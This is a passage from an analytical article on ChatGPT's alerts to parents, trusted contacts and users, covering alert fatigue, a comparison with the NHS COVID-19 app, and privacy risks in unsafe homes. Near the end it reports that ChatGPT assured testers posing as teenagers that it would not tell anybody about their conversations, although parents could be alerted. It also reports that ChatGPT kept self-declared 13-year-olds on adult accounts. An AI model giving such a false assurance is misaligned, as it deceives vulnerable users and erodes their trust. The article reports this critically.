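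The effect of repeated warnings is even harder to measure, because people who respond to the first one drop out. Suppose that 1,000 users receive a warning. Of these, 800 are easily deterred and have a 90% chance of stopping after any warning, while the other 200 are persistent and have a 10% chance:

| Warning | Users who receive it | Users who stop | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |
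| Second | 260 | 90 | 35% |
| Third | 170 | 23 | 14% |

The response rate falls sharply even though no user has become less responsive, because the later warnings went mostly to people who were never likely to stop. Someone who saw only the last column might diagnose alert fatigue and redesign the message. To detect fatigue, the company would have to randomly vary how many warnings similar users receive. OpenAI's escalating penalties complicate this, since a third violation may bring a longer restriction as well as another message.

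### Comparison with exposure notification

| | NHS COVID-19 app | Alert to a parent | Notice to a trusted contact | Warning about abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to opt in | both people in an encounter | parent and teenager | user and contact | nobody |
| Human review first | no | usually | yes | not stated |
| What the recipient learns | that they had a risky encounter, but not with whom | which child, and the type of concern | who it is, and that suicide came up | the consequences, and where to find help |
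| What acting on it involves | up to 14 days at home | a difficult conversation | a difficult conversation | giving up the search, perhaps seeking help |

Low uptake limits parental alerts less than it limited exposure notification. If 30% of teenagers on ChatGPT have a linked parent, alerts can cover all of them, whereas an exposure app with the same uptake might cover only 9% of encounters, because both people need the app. However, families who link their accounts are probably the ones who already talk about the problems that trigger alerts, so coverage may be lowest where an alert would help most. Teenagers who registered as adults are another gap in coverage. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT never moved such accounts to the teenage version, even after testers told it they were 13.

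Recipients also have less reason to ignore the message than people asked to quarantine, because talking to their child won't lose them a week's wages. Even if only one alert in 20 were correct and each took half an hour to discuss, parents would spend a total of ten hours for every teenager in danger, and few would think the other conversations a waste of time. A parent or friend might still put off the conversation for fear of saying the wrong thing, which is probably why OpenAI's guidance includes suggested wording.

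These recipients seem unlikely to develop alert fatigue because OpenAI describes serious cases as rare. In the 450-prompt test, no more alerts followed the first two as the sensitive conversations continued. The NHS app also held back further alerts for a time, but a countdown on their phones reminded its users. A parent who overlooks the only message may get no other sign that anything is wrong.

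### Privacy and unsafe homes

Even an alert that quotes nothing a teenager wrote tells parents something the teenager may have deliberately kept from them. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) accepts that teenagers' safety can conflict with their privacy and freedom, and puts safety first. The company tries to limit the intrusion by sending alerts only for serious concerns and leaving out the conversation.

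A parent who learns from an alert only that there is a concern about self-harm can't tell whether it arose from a plan, a short story or worry about a friend, and may demand to see the teenager's phone. Vidhya Ramalingam, whose organisation Moonshot advised OpenAI on the alerts about violence, called for notifying parents "with a route to more context". Parents can contact OpenAI's support staff, but they will not get the transcript.

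Teenagers may also not know that their parents can be alerted. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a reporter that ChatGPT assured testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations. If a parent then receives an alert, the teenager has good reason to feel deceived and may not confide in a chatbot, or perhaps in anyone, the next time. Adults with a trusted contact get a message before the review starts, but OpenAI's terms for parental alerts don't mention one for teenagers.

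The most serious danger is that the alert goes to a parent who is causing the distress. A teenager who tells ChatGPT that they want to die because their father beats them could set off an alert to the father. OpenAI justifies its identity checks by citing the danger of connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or "a bad actor", but these checks can only confirm who the parent is, not whether the home is safe. Linking is voluntary and the teenager can end it, but OpenAI then notifies the parent, which may deter a teenager who is afraid of that parent.

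Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. This lets some teenagers choose the safer parent, but it leaves no second adult to alert if the linked parent is the danger. The published terms do not cover what reviewers should do when a conversation describes abuse at home. At launch, OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Letting teenagers name a backup adult, such as a grandparent, would give reviewers someone else to alert when a parent is the danger.
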